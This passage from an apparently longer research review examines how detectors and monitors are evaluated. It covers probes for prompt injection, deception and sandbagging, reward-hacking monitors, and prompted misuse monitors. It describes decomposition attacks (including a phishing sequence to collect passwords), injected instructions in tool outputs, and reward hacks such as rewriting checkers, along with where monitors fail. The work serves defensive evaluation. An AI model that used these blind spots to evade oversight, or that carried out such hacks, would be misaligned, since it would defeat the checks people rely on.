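| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are Fomin's own figures. Subtracting the rounded AUCs gives 16.9 for the last one.)

The 8-point gap in AUC is a 22-fold difference in how often the probe puts a harmful–benign pair in the wrong order. It misorders 4 in every 1,000 pairs at an AUC of 0.996 and 88 in every 1,000 at 0.912.

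Six of the datasets come with official test sets that their creators had set aside. The Llama probe's AUC on those was 0.997, no lower than with random folds. A separate test set evidently doesn't make the test harder if its prompts come from the same source as the fitting data. The probe's accuracy on these six datasets shows how much the gap varies:

| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
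| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the gaps between the columns are rough estimates, especially the small ones. The results also depended heavily on the language model. With LODO, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents that use tools, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. With random folds, the two probes scored almost the same (0.996 and 0.998), so those scores could not have predicted this difference.

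Some details of the method slightly raise or lower the LODO scores. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, and AUC needs both kinds, so Fomin had to pool the predictions from all the rounds. Pooling compares scores from 17 separately fitted probes, which may not be on the same scale, and this would tend to lower the AUC. But when comparing the four models, Fomin picked the layer of each model that did best under LODO, which slightly inflates the held-out scores. Exact duplicates across datasets also inflate them slightly, because holding out one dataset leaves copies of some of its prompts in the others. These duplicates were all benign prompts and made up 10.5% of the benchmark.

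### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a probe can label them all correctly just by recognizing the dataset. The equivalent of Ploton and colleagues' coordinates-only control here is a classifier that is given only the name of a prompt's dataset and scores the prompt by the share of that dataset that is malicious. Based on Fomin's counts, this classifier would have an accuracy of about 90% and an AUC of about 0.97 on a random split. On a held-out dataset, it would do no better than chance. An AUC of 0.996 with random folds is therefore much weaker evidence that a probe can recognize attacks than it appears to be.

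A probe can imitate the name-only classifier only if the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from, and they do. Fomin trained a classifier to identify each prompt's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing at random among the 18 datasets. A probe could therefore take the shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it does. Any decent representation of text would separate an Enron email from a trivia question, because they are about different things.

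To look for shortcuts inside the detector itself, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. Fomin fitted a linear classifier to these features and then refitted it with each dataset left out. The retention of feature j is

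rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and wⱼ(without i) is its weight after refitting without dataset i. If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data and drops to 0.5 without one of the datasets, its retention is 0.25, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

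By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) and 22 of the 50 for Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the Llama share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts hardly distinguished malicious prompts from benign ones, so a simple check might have exposed them. The other six fired much more often on malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

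Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap between random folds and LODO. Other features seem to carry the same information. Fomin got better evidence about the cause by removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made practically no difference. Detection rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. So the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, which makes sense because these datasets differ partly in the kind of attack their creators collected.

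That overlap probably explains why the standard remedies did so little. Fomin tried seven, including training against a second classifier that predicts the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the attack categories, and deleting the shortcut features. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap either, since accuracy on five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and benign prompts was still 12.5 points lower on average under LODO than with random folds.

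### Is a dataset a large enough block?

Most of the datasets share a kind of attack with at least one other, so holding out one dataset usually tests a detector on a known type of attack from a new source. To test it on a new type, a developer has to hold out every dataset of that type at once, which is leave-one-category-out testing (LOCO). Fomin ran this on the Llama probe for four categories. It lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6 points:

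| Category held out | Accuracy, LODO | Accuracy, LOCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (3) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts (5) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

In the elk study, the score stopped falling once the researchers held out whole animals. Three of these four categories are similar, since most of the fall already appears when single datasets are held out. Harmful requests are the exception. The two datasets in that category have similar activations, and training on one apparently raised the score on the other. A plain request for dangerous instructions also contains none of the trickery that jailbreaks and injections rely on, so a probe fitted only to those is unlikely to flag it.

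The small drop for jailbreaks may be misleading. At least two of the datasets that Fomin lists as mixed, jayavibhav and qualifire, also contain jailbreaks. These datasets don't belong to any of the four categories, so they seem to have stayed in the fitting data while the two jailbreak datasets were held out. This is the block boundary problem again, and it is hard to avoid in a benchmark assembled from other people's datasets, because each creator labels attacks differently.

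Larger blocks don't always give lower scores. Detection of the injections in LLMail, a dataset of attacks planted in emails, improved by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the other two datasets of indirect injections. Accuracy for the category as a whole fell slightly, so detection must have worsened on the other two, which shows that a category average can hide large changes on individual datasets.

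Fomin prefers LODO to LOCO because scores varied more within categories than between them. In the harmful category, the probe caught 90.8% of one dataset and 42.8% of the other. Its detection rate ranged from 63% to 98.9% for indirect injections and from 55.8% to 78.6% for jailbreaks. This variation is a good reason to report every dataset separately, but a weaker reason to reject LOCO, which estimates performance on new types of attack. For someone worried about those, the 44.6% matters more than the 71.1%, even if it comes from only two datasets.

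### Keeping near-copies together

Smaller blocks address the narrower problem that many prompts in these collections are slight variations on each other. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a test harness that runs two kinds of five-fold cross-validation on a commercial detector, using 12,111 prompts from 16 benchmarks. One assigns each prompt to a fold at random. The other puts all the pieces of a long prompt in the same fold, and does the same with near-duplicates, meaning prompts that share at least about 80% of their distinct five-character strings. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the detector gains from having seen near-copies.

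An earlier version of the harness kept groups together but didn't balance malicious and benign prompts across folds, so the difference between grouped and random folds partly reflected this imbalance. Two splits being compared should differ only in the grouping. Goehausen and Sousa also acknowledge that the comparison is uninformative if a benchmark has no split prompts and no near-duplicates, since grouping then leaves the folds random. A thoroughly reworded or translated attack wouldn't count as a near-duplicate. The headline result, an F1 of 97.4% with false alarms at 1%, comes from the random folds.

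They also run LODO, and the detector did far worse than average on one benchmark with an unusual role-playing structure. In another check, they compare the detector's finished predictions with randomly shuffled labels and treat a chance-level result as a sign that nothing leaked between folds. But any set of predictions will be at chance against shuffled labels, whether or not there was leakage.

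For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) had a language model paraphrase prompts from public datasets, and put all versions of each original prompt on the same side of the benchmark's split. Their best detector, a fine-tuned classifier, still reached an F1 of 0.988 on the test set, where it flagged only 1.2% of benign prompts.

They then ran the detector on 872 benign prompts from public collections of chats and instructions, filtered for topics such as security and system prompts. It wrongly flagged 31% of them, though the filter makes this a stress test and not an estimate for ordinary traffic. Keeping paraphrases together had removed the most obvious leak, but the test score was still a poor guide to the detector's behavior on prompts from elsewhere.

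Shire and Kim also tried a repair that resembles what a company might do after an incident. They added harmless prompts about security to the training data, similar in style to some of the test prompts they had written. False alarms on their own test prompts nearly disappeared, but the false alarm rate on outside prompts stayed well above their 10% target. If they had tested the repair only on their own prompts, it would have looked successful.

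### Shared attacks and shared formats

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, directly measured the overlap between fitting and test data for released detectors. Liu found that repeated text, which developers usually check for when they worry about this overlap, may be the wrong thing to look for.

Liu tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo simulates an agent doing office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. For the last two, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls without a language model, so everything the tools returned was certain to be benign. Liu then replayed the same calls with an attack planted in the data and compared the two sets of outputs to find which ones contained the attack.

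PIGuard scored highest of the detectors on BIPIA. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on each benchmark, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, 52.7% in τ-bench and 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half, and no string from the test half appeared in PIGuard's data, so the split is clean by the usual standards. The 95.1% comes from the test half alone, and including the training half raises it only to 97.9%. Holding out the attack strings therefore lowered the score by less than 3 points, while changing the benchmark lowered it by 42 points for τ-bench and 93 for AgentDojo.

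PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short standalone prompts. Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. The comparison is rough because so few attacks were new to PIGuard, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it in a new setting. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had no detectable training overlap with any of the three. However, its developers had trained it on the same format, using documents and tool outputs with planted instructions.

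At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 74% of the attacks in AgentDojo, but it also flagged 20% of the benign outputs. It gave a score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Reducing false alarms to 1% required a threshold so high that PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the attacks.

Judging from these experiments, developers should probably group examples into blocks by the source and form of the text, as well as by the attack. A benchmark with no repeated attack strings could still give an inflated score if every fitting and test example is an email with an instruction pasted into it.

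Rankings of detectors didn't carry over well between benchmarks either. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For rankings by detection rate, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. One detector's rate fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while another's rose from 20.1% to 95.2%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) likewise reports that the best detector changes with the test, and that a simple model based on word counts performed about as well as much larger ones on one difficult set.

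### Choosing the words of a prompt

Fomin also tested a prompted monitor, by asking the same Llama model to judge 10,054 prompts with four different sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Indirect injections caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Basic, with indirect injection named | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| With three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

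Part of this is the ordinary trade-off between misses and false alarms. The security analyst catches nearly everything because it flags nearly everything of a certain kind, including 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. But naming the attack doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so the wording changes what the model can recognize as well as how readily it flags something.

Keeping the best of these four prompts would be a form of fitting, like Storf and colleagues' choice among 45 candidates. Naming the attack in the prompt would be too, because indirect injection is not an unknown attack for a judge whose instructions mention it, even if the judge was given no examples of it.

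### Thresholds that don't transfer

The AUCs above don't depend on the choice of threshold, which developers usually fit last. In Fomin's LODO runs, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Using 0.5 for every dataset instead would lower F1 by less than 1 point on two of them and by 17 points on BIPIA.

False alarms can rise sharply just because the harmless prompts come from a different source. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, then measured false alarms on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. For a detector called MTK, which uses a model's internal representations, the rate was 23.6% on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but sampling error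 alone would normally put the true rate between about 2% and 8%. A company that had hired enough reviewers to handle a 5% false alarm rate would need about two to five times as many.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a similar test on released detectors, setting each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on the benign prompts in deepset. At that threshold, ProtectAI-v2, a widely used classifier, flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables. A better threshold wouldn't have helped this detector, because its AUC on attacks in such documents was between 0.42 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

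A prompted judge in the same study failed in a different way. On injections that change the model's task without containing anything harmful, such as an instruction to answer in code, its AUC was 0.909. But with the threshold fixed on deepset, it missed 80.5% of these injections and flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents. The judge usually scored attacks higher than benign documents, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, although we can't tell from the AUC how many it would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

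Familiar data may not determine the threshold well. Shire and Kim trained their best detector five times with different random seeds and chose the threshold with the highest F1 each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, yet F1 on the test set hardly changed. Goehausen and Sousa's five folds gave thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65, also with nearly identical F1. If almost every familiar prompt scores close to 0 or close to 1, any threshold in between works about equally well on the benchmark. But the choice of threshold may matter a great deal for a new source whose scores fall in the middle.

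False alarms are easier to fix than missed attacks, because every company has plenty of its own harmless traffic on which to set a threshold. Liu also found that false alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, though false alarms on ordinary prose didn't predict them. But a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on real traffic may catch most of a new attack or almost none of it, and a company can't tell which from harmless traffic.

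### How large is the optimism?

A second LODO run, with more datasets, shows that the answer depends on the measure. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, were mainly interested in how typing errors affect probes, but they also tested five probe designs on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. The simplest, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, scored as follows:

| Measure | Random folds | Whole datasets held out |
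| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.814 |
| Accuracy | above 99% | 77.5% |
| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 38.9% |

The held-out figures for AUC and for attacks caught are averages over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, so the columns don't cover exactly the same data. Still, the same probe loses 18 points by one measure and 58 by another. The 38.9% figure is also generous, because the researchers reset the threshold for each held-out dataset, which requires labeled examples from it. With a threshold fixed in advance, all five designs flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one dataset of benign conversations with tools.

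Across the five designs, the held-out AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, a loss of 8 to 18 points. This is close to the loss of 8 to 16.5 points that Fomin found across four language models. However, the two runs share an author and many datasets, and all the researchers work for the same company, Zenity, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams. Zenity sells security products, which gives it some interest in showing that existing defenses are weak. But the LODO results are as unfavorable to the researchers' own probes as to anyone else's, and Fomin has released the code, so this is probably not a serious problem.

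The other studies, from different groups, point in the same direction. They don't confirm the size of the gap, because none of their figures above compares random folds with held-out datasets for the same detector. I would treat 8 to 18 points of AUC as a reasonable first guess for probes on pooled collections of prompts, but not as a correction to subtract from another benchmark's score.

Fomin lists several reasons for caution about LODO. If the datasets in a collection were made in similar ways, holding one out is too easy a test, and the score will still be too high. If they don't resemble the traffic that the detector will meet, the score could be wrong in either direction. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so LODO doesn't measure how well a detector works against someone who keeps adjusting an attack until it gets through.

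The average is also much less precise than you would expect from the number of prompts. With random folds, the AUC in the larger run varied by about 0.0001 from fold to fold. With whole datasets held out, the linear probe's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven datasets, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.06. The 18-point loss could easily have been 8 or 28 with a different set of seven datasets. More prompts from the same datasets wouldn't narrow that range, for the same reason that more examples per type barely helped in the two-level model.

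## Experiments that hold out kinds of misbehavior

The closest equivalent of Fomin's category test for monitors that judge what a model does, rather than the prompts it receives, is to fit the monitor on one kind of misbehavior and test it on another. Several research groups did this in 2026 with classifiers, probes and prompted models. Some monitors failed almost completely, while others did nearly as well as on the kinds they were fitted on. In most of these experiments, something else changed along with the kind of misbehavior.

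### From insecure code to cheating on tests

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single categories of misbehavior and on their whole training set, then measured its errors on each category of AutoMonitor-Bench.

Before fine-tuning, the model missed 59% of the safety violations in code, where each sample pairs an insecure program with a secure one for the same task. After fine-tuning on more code of this kind, it missed none and flagged only 3% of the benign programs. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code, where a solution might hard-code the expected test answers, rose to 86%.

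The monitor had probably learned to look for security holes, which a program that cheats on its tests may not have. The two kinds of sample also came from different sources, so the 86% reflects a new source as well as a new type. The secure and insecure programs came from existing datasets, while Yang and colleagues made the gaming samples from public programming exercises by adding hints that the scoring was exploitable. One hint was that the system accepts the model's own report of whether the tests passed.

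After fine-tuning on the full training set, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the original model. The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether the full set included specification gaming, so this may not have been a test on a new type. Yang and colleagues say that they collected the set on the same principles as the benchmark, which covers all three categories. But they also say that the purpose was to fit on known, easily triggered misbehavior and test on unseen kinds, and they call specification gaming "unseen" when they report the 70%. The most natural reading is that the full set covered only safety violations and sycophancy. If it did include specification gaming, the monitor got worse at a type it was fitted on, which would be stranger and more worrying. The run that used only insecure code doesn't have this ambiguity.

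It is also unclear how much of the increase from 49% to 70% reflects a loss of ability. Fine-tuning on the full set lowered false alarms overall, so the monitor may have become more reluctant to flag anything. An AUC would help separate the two explanations, but the study measures only yes/no answers.

By contrast, a monitor fitted on question-answering samples of sycophancy and bias missed very little in almost every category, including those it was not fitted on, but its false alarm rates were between 64% and 93%. Someone who looked only at the miss rates would wrongly conclude that it transferred extremely well.

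### Judging the request or the action

The wording of a prompt can also limit a monitor to one type of misbehavior. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested prompted monitors on two ways of misusing an agent. In one, a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In one transcript, the user asks for information about a company's employee portal, then an email written as if by its IT department, then a new email account to send it from, and later a file of the replies, which contain passwords. The other attack is prompt injection through a tool's output.

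One language model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, completed the transcripts for both attacks, including the simulated tool outputs. With the same model as the monitor, three prompts gave these AUCs:

| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition | Injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current message only; rates the agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation; rates the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
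| Whole conversation; rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

The monitor that rates intent does well on decomposition but performs close to chance on injection. Asking it about the agent's action instead fixes this and lowers its decomposition score by less than 1 point.

The benign examples are the main reason. Benign decomposition transcripts contain harmless requests, so a monitor can recognize them by checking whether the requests add up to something malicious. But every injection transcript contains the attacker's instruction, even the benign ones, in which the agent refuses it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that rates the content of the conversation therefore finds the same malicious instruction in malicious and benign transcripts, and any threshold low enough to flag anything gave false alarms on at least 63% of the benign ones. A monitor that rates the agent's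 latest action can distinguish agents that obey the instruction from agents that refuse it.

The two tests differ in what counts as benign as well as in the attack. Pramod and colleagues showed that this matters by making copies of the harmful decomposition transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through. The monitor that rates intent gave the refusal message a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with every language model except the smallest, which gave 6.9. It evidently had the same weakness on the familiar attack, but the original benign examples couldn't expose it. The monitors that rate actions did better, but with most models they still flagged 28 to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10%. A developer who holds out kinds of misbehavior but draws all the benign cases from one familiar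 pool could miss this kind of failure.

Injection is a new type of attack for only some of the prompts. The prompt that rates intent describes "a series of subtasks" that together may serve some goal, which is nearly a definition of decomposition, so injection is a fair example of a new type for that prompt. The successful prompt tells the monitor to ignore malicious content from users and tools except as context, as someone would write after thinking about injections that the agent refuses. Its score of 0.985 is therefore on a type that the researchers had in mind, and we would need a third type of attack to know how well the prompt transfers. The simplest prompt, which mentions neither attack and covers only one message at a time, still scored above 0.9 on both. This result is more modest but probably better evidence that a monitor can handle a type its prompt doesn't describe.

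A more capable model didn't compensate for the unsuitable prompt. Across Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the intent monitor's AUC on injections stayed between 0.58 and 0.71, while the action monitor's rose from 0.81 with the smallest model to 0.98 with the largest.

Pramod and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, classifiers that judge text against a list of harmful topics. Llama Guard's AUC fell from 0.913 on decomposition to 0.803 on injection, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.897 to 0.634. Neither list has a category for an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard's list with one written for the benchmark helped a little on decomposition but not on injection.

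### Probes for deception

How well an activation probe transfers to unseen kinds of misbehavior depends on which features of the activations it uses. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) fitted a probe on examples of a model deceiving someone in role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct throughout. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

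Probes fitted on each target dataset scored between 0.936 and 0.950 on insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging. These scores come from five-fold cross-validation within each dataset, so they may be higher partly because the probes learned quirks of that dataset. The gap between these scores and the role-play probe's scores probably overestimates how much the role-play probe lost by not having seen the new kind of deception.

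The activations already contained most of the information needed for transfer. Yoo and Skapars took the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, the directions along which the activations vary most. They used labeled target examples to choose about 8 to 15 of these components, then fitted the probe's weights on role-play data alone. AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The original probe had given too much weight to features that were useful only in the role-play data.

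Nobody can choose components this way for a type of misbehavior that hasn't appeared yet. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a version that needs no target examples. They gave a language model the role-play examples at the two ends of each component and had it describe the contrast between them and rate how well that contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe fitted on the 19 components with the best ratings scored 0.881 on the same insider-trading dataset, recovering 78% of the possible gain, and 0.662 on sandbagging, recovering 25%. The experiment used one source dataset and one probed model, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

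### Sixteen names for deception

Holding out a type of misbehavior requires deciding where one type ends and the next begins. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether human categories are a good basis for drawing these boundaries.

They fitted each probe on pairs of examples containing the same factual statement, one after an instruction to be honest and the other after an instruction to deceive. They made separate probes for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluffing, forgery and white lies, by changing only the instructions. For each type, they also generated a synthetic test set in which half the responses show that type of deception and half are honest. The probed model (Gemma 2 9B), the facts and the method of making the test sets were the same for every type, so this experiment comes closer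 than the others to varying only the type of deception.

If the 16 types were distinct to the model, the probe designed for each type should be the best at detecting it. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking. It also beat a generic deception probe for 12 types. The categories are therefore meaningful but weakly separated. Many probes transferred successfully between types, doing well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery even when they were designed for something else.

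Natarajan and colleagues then grouped the probes by how strongly their scores correlated on existing datasets. The 16 types fell into four groups:

| Group | Types of deception |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure |
| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretense |
| 4 | Counterfeiting |

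Correlations within the first group averaged 0.85, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 in the second and third. If a developer held out only forgery, the held-out block would be too small, because white lies and tricks would remain in the fitting data, and a probe fitted on those would score nearly the same as one fitted on forgery. Human intuition also puts some boundaries in the wrong place. The probe for forgery behaves like the one for white lies, and the probe for counterfeiting isn't much like any other, although most people would group forgery with counterfeiting.

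These groups may not hold for other monitors, because they come from one layer of one model and each type of deception is represented by a single pair of instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Some of the instructions differed only in wording and weren't aimed at particular types, so two types could look different just because their instructions were worded differently. Testing a second pair of instructions for each type would show how much of the grouping is due to wording.

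Natarajan and colleagues found that performance varied much more across ten existing deception datasets than across synthetic tests. The generic probe's AUC averaged 0.689. It was highest, at 0.984, in a game where the model had instructions to lie, and lowest, at 0.374 (worse than guessing), on questions that pressured the model to lie. Probes fitted on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

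That is a difference of about 30 points, compared with 8 to 18 for the prompt detectors, but it reflects a larger change, because the generic probe had seen only short factual statements and the test sets contained whole conversations. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average to 0.797 by using the test results to choose the best of the 16 specialized probes for each dataset. They call this a ceiling, and a company could approach it only if it knew in advance which type of deception to expect.

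### Reward hacks from an unfamiliar dataset

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task intended. It overlaps heavily with specification gaming. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, brought together 11 public datasets of such behavior and ran their main experiments on six of them, with 5,021 responses in total. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B six times, leaving out one dataset each time. The table gives the AUC on the omitted dataset:

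| Omitted dataset | Responses | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average of the six | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Unlike the fine-tuning on insecure code, this mostly helped. The monitor improved on five of the six unfamiliar datasets, by 24 points on one of them. It dropped 14 points on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks, which consists of short tasks whose prompts state an exploitable scoring rule. That drop is well beyond the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Leaving out this dataset also removes about 40% of the responses, so the monitor had the least data to learn from in that round. A reinforcement-learning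 run that rewarded the model for well-calibrated probabilities avoided the drop, but its gain of 1.8 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fine-tuned monitor's ranking improved, but its probabilities got worse. Its average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, more than doubled from 0.550 to 1.373, so it evidently assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers. This matters for any company that has to choose a threshold before seeing the new data.

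Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on responses from all six datasets and tested it on other responses from those datasets, with no prompt appearing in both the training and test data. The AUC was 0.997, about 10 points above the average for datasets left out of training. The two figures average over datasets differently, but the gap is within the range that Fomin and colleagues found for prompt detectors.

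Fine-tuning gave no benefit when the answer format changed as well. The benchmark has a second part in which a model picks from multiple-choice answers, the only part that contains sycophancy. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice examples gave an AUC of 0.999 on that part but 0.492 on the open-ended responses, where the original model had scored 0.783. Fine-tuning on open-ended responses lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.587 to 0.445. Sycophancy is a different failure from tampering with a test, but a monitor trained only on multiple-choice answers may also do badly on a long transcript simply because the format is unfamiliar.

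### What changed along with the type

None of these experiments changes the type and keeps everything else the same:

| Experiment | Also changed | Stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, insecure code to specification gaming | Source datasets, how the misbehavior was elicited | Programming tasks, model used as monitor |
| Pramod and colleagues, decomposition to injection | Source dataset, who issues the harmful instruction, kind of benign example | Model that completed the transcripts |
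| Yoo and Skapars, role-play to other deception | Dataset, task | Probed model |
| Natarajan and colleagues, 16 synthetic types | Wording of instructions and scenarios | Probed model, facts, method of making the tests |
| Quan and colleagues, open-ended to multiple-choice | Source datasets, answer format | Model used as monitor |

Quan and colleagues' figures offer slight evidence that the source of a response can matter more than its type of misbehavior. One of their misbehavior categories is reward tampering, where a model alters the code that computes its score. Across their six open-ended datasets, this category has 334 responses, the same number as Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which a model can win by rewriting the checker. The two sets of responses are therefore almost certainly the same. If so, leaving out Countdown-Code removed the whole category from the fitting data, and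 the monitor still reached an AUC of 0.999.

The monitor did worst on School of Reward Hacks, which contains two categories of misbehavior that were still present in the fitting data. One is gaming a surface feature of the answer, such as padding a letter with positive words, and the other is passing an automatic check without a real solution. Both also occur in the Jozdien dataset. So the monitor did better on an apparently new type of misbehavior than on known types from a new source.

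This is only one comparison, and it has a fairly ordinary explanation. Some of the other datasets include models that modify tests, which is close to rewriting a checker, though the benchmark categorizes it separately. Rewriting a checker also seems easy to detect, since the model scored 0.969 before any fine-tuning. Still, the comparison shows why a low score on a held-out category shouldn't be attributed to the category alone. Separating the effect of the category from that of the source requires a benchmark in which several sources contain each category.

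### Monitors with no examples to learn from

Strong prompted models did better than most of the fitted monitors. Quan and colleagues gave six off-the-shelf language models the same instructions, with no examples, and asked for the probability that each response was reward hacking. These five covered all six datasets:

| Model | AUC, all responses pooled | AUC, average over datasets | False alarms |
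| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

(The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 0.960 on five of the datasets before its developer withdrew it from public access.)

The false alarm rates use a threshold of 50%, which nobody tuned on these data. The two best models, both inexpensive, were right about 93% of the time at that threshold, which is strong performance on a varied collection of hacks.

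A random split would lead a developer to choose the fine-tuned monitor, but holding out datasets would favor a prompted one. On familiar datasets, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.962 for the best prompted model. On datasets left out of its fitting data, it averaged 0.895, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was prompted without any fitting, averaged 0.951 over the same six datasets. The 0.997 comes from only 514 responses, but the differences are large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

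Prompted models did less well on the transcripts most like real agent work. MALT and TRACE contain long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. The four strongest models in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on these two datasets than on the other four, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on MALT and TRACE. Quan and colleagues caution that length, tool format, the mix of hacks and the labeling method all differ between the two groups, so transcript length may not be the cause. The same four models were also least accurate on hacks that manipulate the surrounding software, for example by changing a timeout, but only 43 responses contained such hacks.

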